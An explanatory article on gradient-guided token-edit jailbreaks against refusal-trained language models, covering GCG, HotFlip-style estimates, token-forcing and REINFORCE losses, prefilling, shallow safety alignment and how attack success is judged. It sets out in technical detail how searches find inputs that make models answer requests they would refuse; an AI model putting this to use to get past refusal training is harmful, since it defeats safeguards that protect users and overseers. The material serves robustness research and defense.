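# Gradient-guided token edits as attacks on aligned language models

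## Tokens, gradients and refusal training

Gradient-guided token edits are attacks on language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Using a copy of the model, the attacker computes how its output responds to small changes in the input. The attacker then uses this to choose which pieces of text to replace, insert, delete or place next to a request, until the model answers a request it would have refused. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. These attacks began to work reliably on chat models in 2023, after a decade of similar work on image and text classifiers. Researchers use them mostly to measure how reliably a model refuses when given the worst input they can find.

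### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, word pieces or characters that the model reads as single units. The full set of a model's tokens is its vocabulary, of size V. *Tokenization*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary. The method starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a body of text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words are split into parts. In an example from the course text *Tokenizers*, "unforeseen" becomes "un", "fore" and "seen".

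Each token has a number, which serves only as an index. In the tutorial *Embeddings*, the token for "cat" with a space before it is number 9059 in a vocabulary of 248,320. The network works on the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token inside the model (1,024 numbers in this case). The embeddings are stored in a table with V rows, one per token, and training sets their values.

Looking up a token's row in the embedding table gives the same result as multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the table. A one-hot vector has a one at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a toy vocabulary contains "tea", "milk" and "jam", with embeddings (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4). The one-hot vector for "milk" is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the table gives (0.2, 0.7), the second row. Software fetches the row directly because that is faster. The one-hot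 form matters to an attacker because it represents the choice of token as numbers, so the attacker can differentiate with respect to it.

A language model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", and then gives the full stop 0.5, the probability of "Paris." is 0.4.

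A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a desired output. For text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the desired text's probability. This loss is zero when the model gives that text a probability of 1, and it grows as the text becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.4 the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6.

### Chat templates and refusal training

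*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, explains that chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens. A chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into that sequence. If a user asks for a lemonade recipe, the sequence might contain a system message with general directions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that ends the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without that last marker, a model may continue the user's message. Formats differ even between models tuned from the same base model, and a model performs much worse with the wrong markers.

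An attacker controls the user's text but not the system message or the markers that the chat template adds. On most chat models, some fixed tokens therefore come between the attacker's last token and the first token of the reply.

Refusal training comes after a base model has learned to continue text from the internet. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual techniques. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback steers it towards outputs that human annotators prefer. When the examples and preferences favour refusing harmful requests, the model learns to open its reply with a refusal, such as an apology followed by "I can't do that". *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues,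 2023) calls this a refusal message. In this literature, "aligned model" means a model trained to refuse harmful requests, though the term has a broader meaning elsewhere.

There is some evidence that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to give them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an aligned model from 2023, 100 times without any attack and with ordinary randomness in its choice of tokens. A second language model, acting as judge, found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The researchers, reading the answers informally, put the share at about 42%. They offer this explanation, "probabilistic suppression", only as a hypothesis because some of the answers were incoherent. If it is right, an attacker only has to raise the probability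 of answers the model can already give.

### Gradients, pixels and words

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on increases. If there are two such numbers and the gradient is (3, −1), raising the first by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. The loss rises fastest in the direction of the gradient and falls fastest in the opposite direction. These rates hold near the current point and become less reliable further away.

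Developers train a model by repeatedly computing the gradient with respect to its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and moving the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input.

Gradient-guided attacks work on images almost without adjustment. Pixel brightness is nearly continuous, so the attacker can shift every pixel slightly, compute the gradient again and repeat, and the result of each step is still an image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the method to two groups who found it independently in 2013. It notes that gradient methods apply directly to images because the image domain is continuous, while text is discrete.

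A small step from "milk" in the toy table leads to something like (0.21, 0.68), which is no token's embedding. Each position in a text can hold only one of V tokens, and the gradient's prediction may be badly off for a jump from one token to another. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 248,320 gives about 10^108 ways to fill 20 positions. Attackers can search over vectors that match no token, but they then have to convert the result back into tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 search method, uses gradients to shortlist single-token replacements. Jain and colleagues estimate that it takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision.

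### What the attacker can see

Gradient-guided token edits require white-box access, which here means access to the model's weights and therefore its gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. NIST defines white-box access more strictly, requiring that the attacker also know the training data. It calls an attacker who has the parameters but not the data "gray-box", a label that would cover much of the work on open language models.

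White-box attacks are worth studying because they test a model against the worst adversary, which is NIST's reason for analysing them, and because token edits found on an open model sometimes transfer to a closed one whose weights the attacker has never seen. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the objection that anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals by further training and doesn't need token edits, which seems right for an attacker with an open model.

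### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of test requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful. The usual test set is AdvBench, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced along with GCG. It has 500 harmful strings, which a model must reproduce exactly for the attack to succeed, and 500 harmful instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts. Most later work uses the instructions. *Intent Laundering* (2026), which counts 520 entries, found heavy duplication and an overuse of blatant trigger words in them, and concluded that results on such data can be inflated. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 without the near-duplicates.

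The success rate also depends on the number of tries. If a request counts as broken once any of K replies passes the judge, and each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the chance of success over 90 tries is about 60%.

Word matching takes the least compute of any method for judging whether an attack succeeded. The version in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a success if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message from the provider. This method always gives the same result for the same reply, but it counts an off-topic reply as a success as easily as a real answer.

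Some researchers use a judging model to score the reply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) gives a refusal zero. Any other reply gets two marks from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is. The score is the sum of the marks minus 2, divided by 8. For example, marks of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which counts as a success at the common threshold of 0.5. Other researchers train a classifier to judge replies. Human judgment remains the reference, although *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that expert review is too costly for large evaluations.

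Nguyen and colleagues ran three of these judges on the same 50 requests, with and without GCG. Their judging model followed the StrongREJECT rules.

| Model | Input | Word matching | Classifier | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Request alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2-7B | With GCG | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | Request alone | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | With GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
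| Qwen3-8B | Request alone | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | With GCG | 74% | 24% | 28% |

On Vicuna, GCG adds 60 percentage points as measured by word matching and 10 as measured by the judging model. Across eight kinds of attack, the averages were 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. On some attacks the classifier counted many more successes than the judging model, so it was not simply the strictest of the three. These results come from single runs on 50 requests, and nobody had checked this judging model against human labels in this setting.

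Studies disagree about how far to trust automated judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. On 400 replies, some of them to GCG prompts, the best judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly reported a success in 5.8% of failed cases. That judge and the data set come from the same earlier work, which may inflate its score, but it also ranked first on a second data set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy was barely above chance. Its human raters graded 6,642 replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and gave 1,437 of them a score of 3 or higher, which counted as harmful.

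Part of the gap comes from how the replies were chosen. All 6,642 had already passed an automated judge, so the sample lacked the easy refusals that any judge gets right. The result is therefore a poor guide to accuracy over all replies, but it is a reason for caution about the replies counted in a reported success rate. A difference of a few points between two attacks means very little when different judges scored them.

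### The position in mid-2023

In June 2023, it was still unclear whether automatic text attacks could break aligned models. That month, Carlini and colleagues tested two existing search methods. ARCA changes tokens one position at a time, while GBDA optimises a blend of tokens. Each could set up to 30 tokens in the user's message to try to make the model produce one to three tokens of toxic text. With the adversarial tokens after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no chat training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, which the researchers treated as aligned. GBDA succeeded 16% and 1% of the time, respectively.

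To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with a guaranteed solution. GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for instance, but putting "The first name [" before "Barack" makes a closing bracket likely. They used brute force to collect cases in which some known sequence of tokens produced a very rare continuation, then tested whether each attack could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Attacks that miss so many known solutions cannot certify a model as safe, so their low success rates on Vicuna were little evidence that it was robust.

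Carlini and colleagues got the opposite result with images. They attacked four open models that accept both pictures and text, using gradients to adjust the pixels so that the reply would begin with a chosen harmful phrase, and succeeded every time. These models convert a picture into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, so the attacks showed that some such vectors defeat the refusal training, though not that any sequence of real tokens could do the same. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would find such a sequence. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG, which by their own count succeeded on 99 of 100 AdvBench instructions against Vicuna-7B.

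## Edits, budgets and the target response

A gradient-guided token edit solves an optimisation problem with a constraint. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, write it as

minimise ℓ(f(x̃)) over all x̃ in G(x).

Here x is the original prompt, x̃ an edited version of it, f the model and ℓ a loss that is low when the model responds as the attacker wants. G(x) is the set of permitted edits. The choice of G(x) and ℓ determines what the attacker searches for.

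### Replacing, inserting and deleting tokens

If each word is one token, the sentence "water the tomato plants" has length L = 4. A replacement swaps the token at one position for another and keeps the length the same. A deletion removes a token. An insertion adds tokens in a slot, which is a gap before, between or after the existing tokens. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) numbers the slots from 0, before the first token, to L, after the last. Adding a prefix is therefore an insertion at slot 0, and adding a suffix is an insertion at slot L.

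| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the token at position 3 | water the pepper plants |
| Delete the token at position 3 | water the plants |
| Insert at slot 2 | water the old tomato plants |
| Insert at slot 0 (prefix) | please water the tomato plants |
| Insert at slot 4 (suffix) | water the tomato plants today |

Jeong and colleagues make multiple insertions from right to left. If "please" went into slot 0 first, every later slot would shift by one, and "old" would land between "water" and "the". Slot L is the end of the user's text, before the chat template's closing markers.

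GCG uses two of these edits. It first inserts a row of filler tokens, such as exclamation marks, at slot L, and then only replaces those tokens. Zou and colleagues write I for the set of positions that can change, and the search chooses one of V tokens for each.

Replacement is the natural edit for a gradient method because each existing position has a one-hot vector to differentiate with respect to, while an empty slot has none. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an early gradient attack on character-level text classifiers, therefore treats an insertion as a chain of replacements. For example, if "cat" is followed by an empty slot, replacing "t" with "r" and the empty slot with "t" produces "cart". A deletion likewise uses replacements to shift the later characters left.

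*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a neater notation. It puts a blank marker between every two letters and at both ends, so "hello" has 11 places, made up of five letters and six blanks. Writing a letter over a blank is an insertion, and writing a blank over a letter is a deletion. Every single edit is therefore one replacement at one of 2L + 1 places, where L is the number of letters. The blanks are removed after the edit.

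### Small budgets and free suffixes

The edit distance between two texts, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Hello" is one edit from "Hallo" and two from "Haloo". An attacker with a budget of k may use any text within distance k of the original. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a classifier k-robust at a text if it assigns the same class to every text within that distance.

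Attacks on classifiers usually have a small edit budget. Ebrahimi and colleagues let their attack change at most 10% of the characters in a news item, and it needed to change 4.18% on average to make the classifier choose the wrong topic. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for an item about a township's anniversary from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). The budget is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Human readers sorted the altered items almost as accurately as the originals (85.71% against 87.49%), so the classifier had made a mistake. Without such a limit, an attacker could replace "good" with "bad" in a film review and count the changed verdict as an error.

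A budget also makes it possible to seek a robustness guarantee. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) aims to check whether a classifier's answer stays the same for every text within k edits of a given sentence.

Someone attacking an aligned model has less reason to keep the changes small. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that some attackers don't need their text to look unmodified, and gives the example of illegally shared PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't care as long as the meaning survives. A person who types an adversarial prompt into a chat window likewise has little need to make it look natural, unless a filter checks for gibberish. GCG therefore puts no limit on how strange the suffix may be. Adding 20 tokens to the four-token sentence above takes 20 insertions and makes it six times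 as long.

GCG leaves the request unchanged, so the model still has the original question to answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested removing this constraint. They first had GCG optimise a 40-token suffix after each request, then had it write an entire 40-token prompt from scratch, with the usual target opening in both cases. On Llama 2, refusals fell from 49.7% to zero. Successes rose from 26.1% to 42.1%, but "unfaithful" replies, which were off-topic, vague or unrealistic, rose from 24.1% to 57.9%. On Gemma-2, the success rate fell from 9.5% to 7.4%. Dropping the request makes refusals rarer, but it also makes it easier for the search to find prompts with a different request.

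### The size of the search

Even with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens and 20 free positions, there are 32,000^20 possible suffixes, or about 10^90, so attacks edit the suffix step by step. The possible single-token edits to a 20-token suffix include about 640,000 replacements (20 positions times 32,000 tokens), about as many insertions, and only 20 deletions.

These numbers largely determine which edits a gradient is useful for. An attacker can try all 20 deletions and measure the loss exactly. Trying all 640,000 replacements at a millisecond each would take more than ten minutes per step, so a fast way to shortlist them is valuable. Changing two positions at once gives about 2 × 10^11 possibilities, so most methods change one at a time.

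This growth also affects attacks with small edit budgets. With a 26-letter alphabet, "hello" has 11 places with 27 ways to fill each, giving 297 combinations and 281 different texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that the number of texts within distance k grows exponentially with k. Their attack therefore repeatedly makes the best single-character change it can find.

An edit budget counted in characters can be very different from one counted in tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives examples for "development", which is a single token in the model it studies. Deleting the "p" gives "develoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel" and "oment". Swapping two letters gives "develpoment", which becomes four tokens. A small edit can therefore replace the word's single embedding with several unrelated ones and shift the position of every later token. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison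 of tokenizers, found that such typos tend to do more harm with tokenizers that use whole-word tokens than with those that use smaller pieces.

No single-token replacement can reproduce a character edit like this, which is one reason gradient methods work on tokens. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided the problem because their classifier treated each character as a token.

### The token-forcing loss

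The attacker also has to choose a loss. Ideally, the attacker would maximise the total probability of all replies that really answer the request. Zhu and colleagues write down this objective and note that nobody can compute it because there are far too many such replies. Attackers usually maximise the probability of one short text instead, called the target opening, such as "Sure, here is a poem about rain:" for a request to write a poem about rain.

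Call the prompt x and the H tokens of the target opening t₁ to t_H. The loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to H. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, call this approach "token forcing". They average over the target's tokens instead of adding, which makes no difference to which prompt is best for a given target.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting only the opening of an answer. Targeting a complete answer would force the model towards one exact text when many others would do, some of them probably more natural for that model. It would also tie the suffix to one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many. They hoped that a model that had begun to comply would continue.

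The target repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix like "never mind, tell me a joke", which would make the model output "Sure" and then a joke. Carlini and colleagues often needed to target only the first token when they attacked models through images, but Zou and colleagues found that text attacks worked best with a longer opening that names the task.

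### Three meanings of "prefix"

Papers on jailbreaks use "prefix" for different pieces of text. In work on where to place adversarial tokens, it means tokens inserted before the request, at slot 0. Zhu and colleagues use it for the target opening, which the model writes at the start of its reply.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe "prefix injection", an instruction in the user's message to begin the reply in a set way. A harmless example is "Begin your answer with 'Absolutely! Here's' and then give me a lemonade recipe". Writing one requires no gradients or access to weights. Wei and colleagues used such instructions to get GPT-4 to answer requests it normally refused. The attack stopped working when they changed the opening to "Hello!", so the wording of the opening mattered.

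In their explanation, the model writes the requested opening because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. It then continues with an answer because refusals rarely follow such openings in the text it learned from. GCG searches for a suffix that produces the same kind of opening but need not contain an instruction to write it. From here on, "prefix" means only adversarial tokens before the request.

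### Why the first tokens of a reply matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that targeting the opening of a reply works because refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

The researchers first tested how much a refusal opening alone reduces harmful replies. The base version of Llama 2, which has no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even a model without refusal training tends to continue a refusal once it has started, so training can make a model look safe just by making those first words likely.

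They then checked whether aligned models depend on this shortcut. They gave an aligned model and its base version the same harmful request, along with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and compared their predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

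A toy calculation shows why this is a weakness. Suppose refusal training cuts the probability of the first token of an unwanted answer from 0.5 to 0.0001, but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.4. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.2 to 0.00004. But if something else supplies the first token, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.4.

An attacker who runs the model can write the first tokens of its reply, which is known as prefilling. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and in 57.0% when 40 were. GCG instead searches for a prompt that leads the model to produce the opening itself.

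Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example replies don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that already opens with a refusal almost never starts to comply, so it has almost no such starts to recover from.

To test this explanation, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which the start of a harmful answer is followed by a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. The success rate of five-token prefilling fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of GCG on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. This is better evidence than the divergence measurements because it shows what happens when the supposed cause is changed. It also suggests that shallow training is only part of the explanation, since GCG still succeeded on about one request in five.

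*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this shallowness to training gradients concentrated on the early tokens of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the information needed for a refusal persists later in the reply. When the marker that opens an assistant's turn was inserted partway through a harmful reply, the model's internal state at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation improved as the reply went on. A model can therefore continue a harmful reply even when its internal state contains a usable signal that the reply is harmful.

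Safety training can reach deeper into a response. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100. Such training doesn't yet seem to be the norm. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested 23 prefill attacks on 50 recent open-weight models from six providers and found the models still highly vulnerable, including those that reason before they answer.

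### Low loss without an answer

The token-forcing loss measures only the opening of the response, so an attack can fail even when the loss is near zero. Thompson and Sklar saw Llama 2 and Phi-3 write the affirmative opening and then refuse. One cause they found was that the search often put part of the target into the adversarial tokens, so that the model would repeat it. Repeating a phrase lowers the loss but does little to make the model comply, and Llama 2 was particularly likely to switch to a refusal after such prompts.

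Zhu and colleagues measured the problem by labelling 800 replies to GCG attacks by hand. The attacks covered 50 requests and four models, and roughly 90% failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. On Gemma-2, with a 20-token suffix, only 4.0% of replies were direct refusals and 67.8% were unfaithful. To rule out a weak search as the cause, they prefilled the target opening, which is equivalent to driving the loss to zero. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher.

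A low success rate for GCG is weak evidence of robustness because the search may have optimised something that has little to do with success. Low success rates were also weak evidence for the older searches that Carlini and colleagues tested, but for a different reason.

A badly chosen opening also makes the search harder. Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-3-8B gave "Here" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ as the first token of its reply to a harmful request, and "Sure" a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. These correspond to losses of about 12.4 and 32.5, so an attack that targets "Sure" starts much further from its goal. When Zhu and colleagues changed "Sure, here is" to "Here is" in the targets for Llama 3, GCG reached a lower loss and succeeded more often.

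Zhu and colleagues then chose openings separately for each model and request. They looked for openings that the model was already fairly likely to produce and that led to a complete, on-topic answer when prefilled. With a 20-token suffix, this raised GCG's success rate from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama 3 and from 11.2% to 42.0% on Gemma-2. The same judging model helped select the openings and scored the final replies, which could have inflated the measured gain, though the improvement also appeared with three other judges. They conclude that newer models may have been trained against the standard openings in a way that does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

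Other researchers have changed the loss itself. *TAO-Attack* (2026) adds a penalty for a refusal that follows the target opening:

L(x) = −log p(target | x) + α log p(refusal | x, target).

The second term falls as the refusal becomes less likely, and α sets the term's weight. Thompson and Sklar train a copy of the model to comply, then search for a prompt that makes the original model's predictions match the copy's. Both methods account for more of the reply than token forcing does, but neither loss directly measures whether the finished reply answers the request.

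### Scoring the whole reply

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replace the fixed opening with a judge's score for the replies that the model actually gives. Their objective is

maximise E[R(y, x̃)] over all permitted x̃,

where y is a reply that the model generates for the edited prompt x̃, R is a score between 0 and 1 from a judging model, and E is the average over the replies the model might give. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this average is the probability of a harmful reply. The request no longer needs protection from edits in principle, because a reply to some other question would get a low score.

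A model generates a reply by picking tokens one at a time, and a gradient can't pass through those picks. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992, avoids this problem by using the fact that the gradient of the average score equals the average of each reply's score times the gradient of its log-probability, log p(y | x̃). The attacker can therefore generate a few replies, have the judge score them, and weight each reply's ordinary log-probability gradient by its score.

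To reduce noise, the attack weights each reply by its score minus the mean score of the other replies. Suppose the aim is to make a model write about rain, and three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45, so the search makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. Token forcing is the special case with one fixed reply, the target opening, which has a score of 1.

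Because an aligned model rarely gives a harmful reply at the start of an attack, random replies alone would offer little guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four replies at each step: the usual affirmative opening, a random reply, the reply formed by taking the most likely token each time, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. On Llama 3, adding only the random reply to the affirmative opening barely changed the success rate. Most of the gain came when the last two were added.

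The experiment kept GCG's other settings the same and tested both objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own judging models.

| Model | GCG with token forcing | GCG with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The same judge guided the search and scored the final result, so some of the gain could come from replies that this judge wrongly accepts. A second experiment partly addresses this concern by using a different judge during the search. In it, Geisler and colleagues added the objective to their projected gradient descent attack, a continuous relaxation. The success rate rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

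The new objective raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23% on a Llama 3 model defended with circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. The 50% in the paper's abstract comes from an easier test, which covered only requests on which the attack had already worked against undefended Llama 3 and started the search from the harmful replies found there. Even the 23% rate shows that the 2% measured under token forcing had overstated the defence's strength.

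Each step of a REINFORCE attack takes more compute than a step of ordinary GCG, because the model has to generate replies and a judge has to score them. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE attacks still outperformed ordinary GCG at most of the running times tested.

They also tested how much the gradient contributes. GCG uses its objective twice, first to propose replacements through the gradient and then to pick the best of those it tries. Using REINFORCE only for the picking, and the old token-forcing gradient for the proposals, still gave strong results. Random proposals did worse than gradient-guided ones, but with REINFORCE for the picking they still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so on this model better ranking of the candidates helped more than the gradient did.

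Most attacks have not adopted this approach. *ECHO* (October 2026) finds that the methods it reviews still optimise for signs of compliance, such as the likelihood of an affirmative opening, and proposes ranking prompts by how harmful the complete reply is.

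## Estimating the effect of a replacement from the gradient

Gradient-guided attacks use a single gradient to make a first-order estimate of how each possible token replacement would change the loss, so they don't have to test every one. The idea comes from HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers. On large language models these estimates are often wrong, and researchers disagree about how much they help the search.

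### A replacement as a vector

Ebrahimi and colleagues represent a replacement as the new token's one-hot vector minus the old token's. This vector has −1 at the old token's place in the vocabulary, +1 at the new token's place and zeros elsewhere. If the vocabulary is "tea", "milk" and "jam", the vector for replacing "tea" with "jam" is (−1, 0, 1).

The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the replacement vector, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the predicted change in loss:

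ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_new − ∂L/∂x_old.

If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1, −0.7), the predicted change for replacing "tea" with "jam" is −0.7 − 0.2 = −0.9.

The same formula has a simple form in terms of embeddings. Because the embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, the chain rule gives the derivative for token i as g·e_i, where g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, e_i is the token's embedding, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Subtracting the old token's derivative from the new token's gives

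ΔL ≈ g·(e_new − e_old).

This is the slope of the loss at the current embedding multiplied by the step to the new one.

One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes g at every position. Multiplying these gradients by the embedding table scores every token in the vocabulary at every position. GCG leaves out the old token's term, which is the same for all candidates at a position and so doesn't affect their ranking there.

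HotFlip looks for the largest predicted increase in loss to make a classifier's correct answer less likely, whereas attacks on aligned models look for the largest predicted decrease in the loss on the target text. To make several changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one, adds up the predicted effects and keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each stage. This method fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence.

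### A toy case where the estimate fails

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, x and y, and the current token a has the embedding (1, 0). The true loss is

L(x, y) = 3 + 0.5(x − 1) − y + 0.5y².

At a, the loss is 3 and the gradient is (0.5, −1), so a small increase in x raises the loss and a small increase in y lowers it. There are three possible replacements:

| Candidate | Embedding | Step from a | Predicted change | True change |
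|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | −0.875 |
| c | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | −3 | +1.5 |
| d | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

For b, the predicted change is 0.5 × (−1) + (−1) × 0.5 = −1. An attacker who trusted the estimate would choose c and raise the loss from 3 to 4.5, although b is the best choice. The loss falls as y increases from 0 to 1, then rises, and by y = 3 it is well above its starting value. The gradient at y = 0 does not capture this later rise. The prediction for d is exact because d changes only x, and the loss is linear in x.

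Later attacks therefore use the estimate only to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one. If b and c are both on the shortlist, comparing their exact losses shows that b is better. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a robustness study, uses this procedure to look for harmful changes to ordinary text. It shortlists 50 tokens at each chosen position, tests them and makes a replacement only if the measured loss goes up.

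Testing candidates takes most of the computation. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) notes that GCG needs one forward and one backward pass to propose its candidates, then a forward pass for each candidate it tests. If the gradient estimate were perfect, the attacker would need to test at most one candidate.

### Why distant tokens are harder to judge

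The error in the toy case is 0.5y², which is 0.125 for b and 4.5 for c. The appendix to *TAO-Attack* assumes a general limit of this kind. If Δ is the step from the old embedding to the new one and ‖Δ‖ is its length, then

true change ≤ g·Δ + (M/2)‖Δ‖²,

where M limits how quickly the gradient can change. In the toy case M is 1. The limit for b is −1 + 0.625 = −0.375, so replacing a with b must lower the loss. The limit for c is −3 + 4.5 = +1.5, which guarantees nothing. Nobody knows a useful value of M for a real language model, but the formula shows why a long step is riskier than a short one with the same predicted benefit.

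Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, compared the estimate's ranking of the tokens on GCG's shortlist with the true ranking in 640 samples. The coefficient of agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.044, so the estimated order within the shortlist was close to random.

Their remedy is to add a penalty for distance:

score = g·e_new + λ‖e_new − e_old‖.

Lower scores are better, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the toy case with λ = 2, adding the penalty to the predicted changes gives scores of 1.24 for b, 3 for c and 2.5 for d, so b ranks first. On real models, the penalty raised the agreement from 0.044 to 0.285, which is a clear improvement, but agreement is still low.

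The attack results fit these measurements. In tests on Llama 2, ordinary GCG, which samples evenly from its shortlist, had an average harmfulness score of 58.2%. A version that favoured tokens with better gradient ranks and skipped suffixes it had already tested scored 59.2%. Adding the distance penalty to that version raised the score to 66.0%, but tripling the penalty lowered it to 58.8%.

Another way to avoid long steps is to consider only nearby tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this when searching for glitch tokens, which a model can't reliably repeat when asked to. It applies the estimate only to the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the current token's, then tests the best eight. In the toy case, keeping only the two nearest tokens would leave b and d, and the estimate would correctly rank b above d. Across ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of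 612 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 guesses, 10.5% more than earlier methods. Those methods looked for known patterns without this kind of gradient search, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction to nearby tokens helped.

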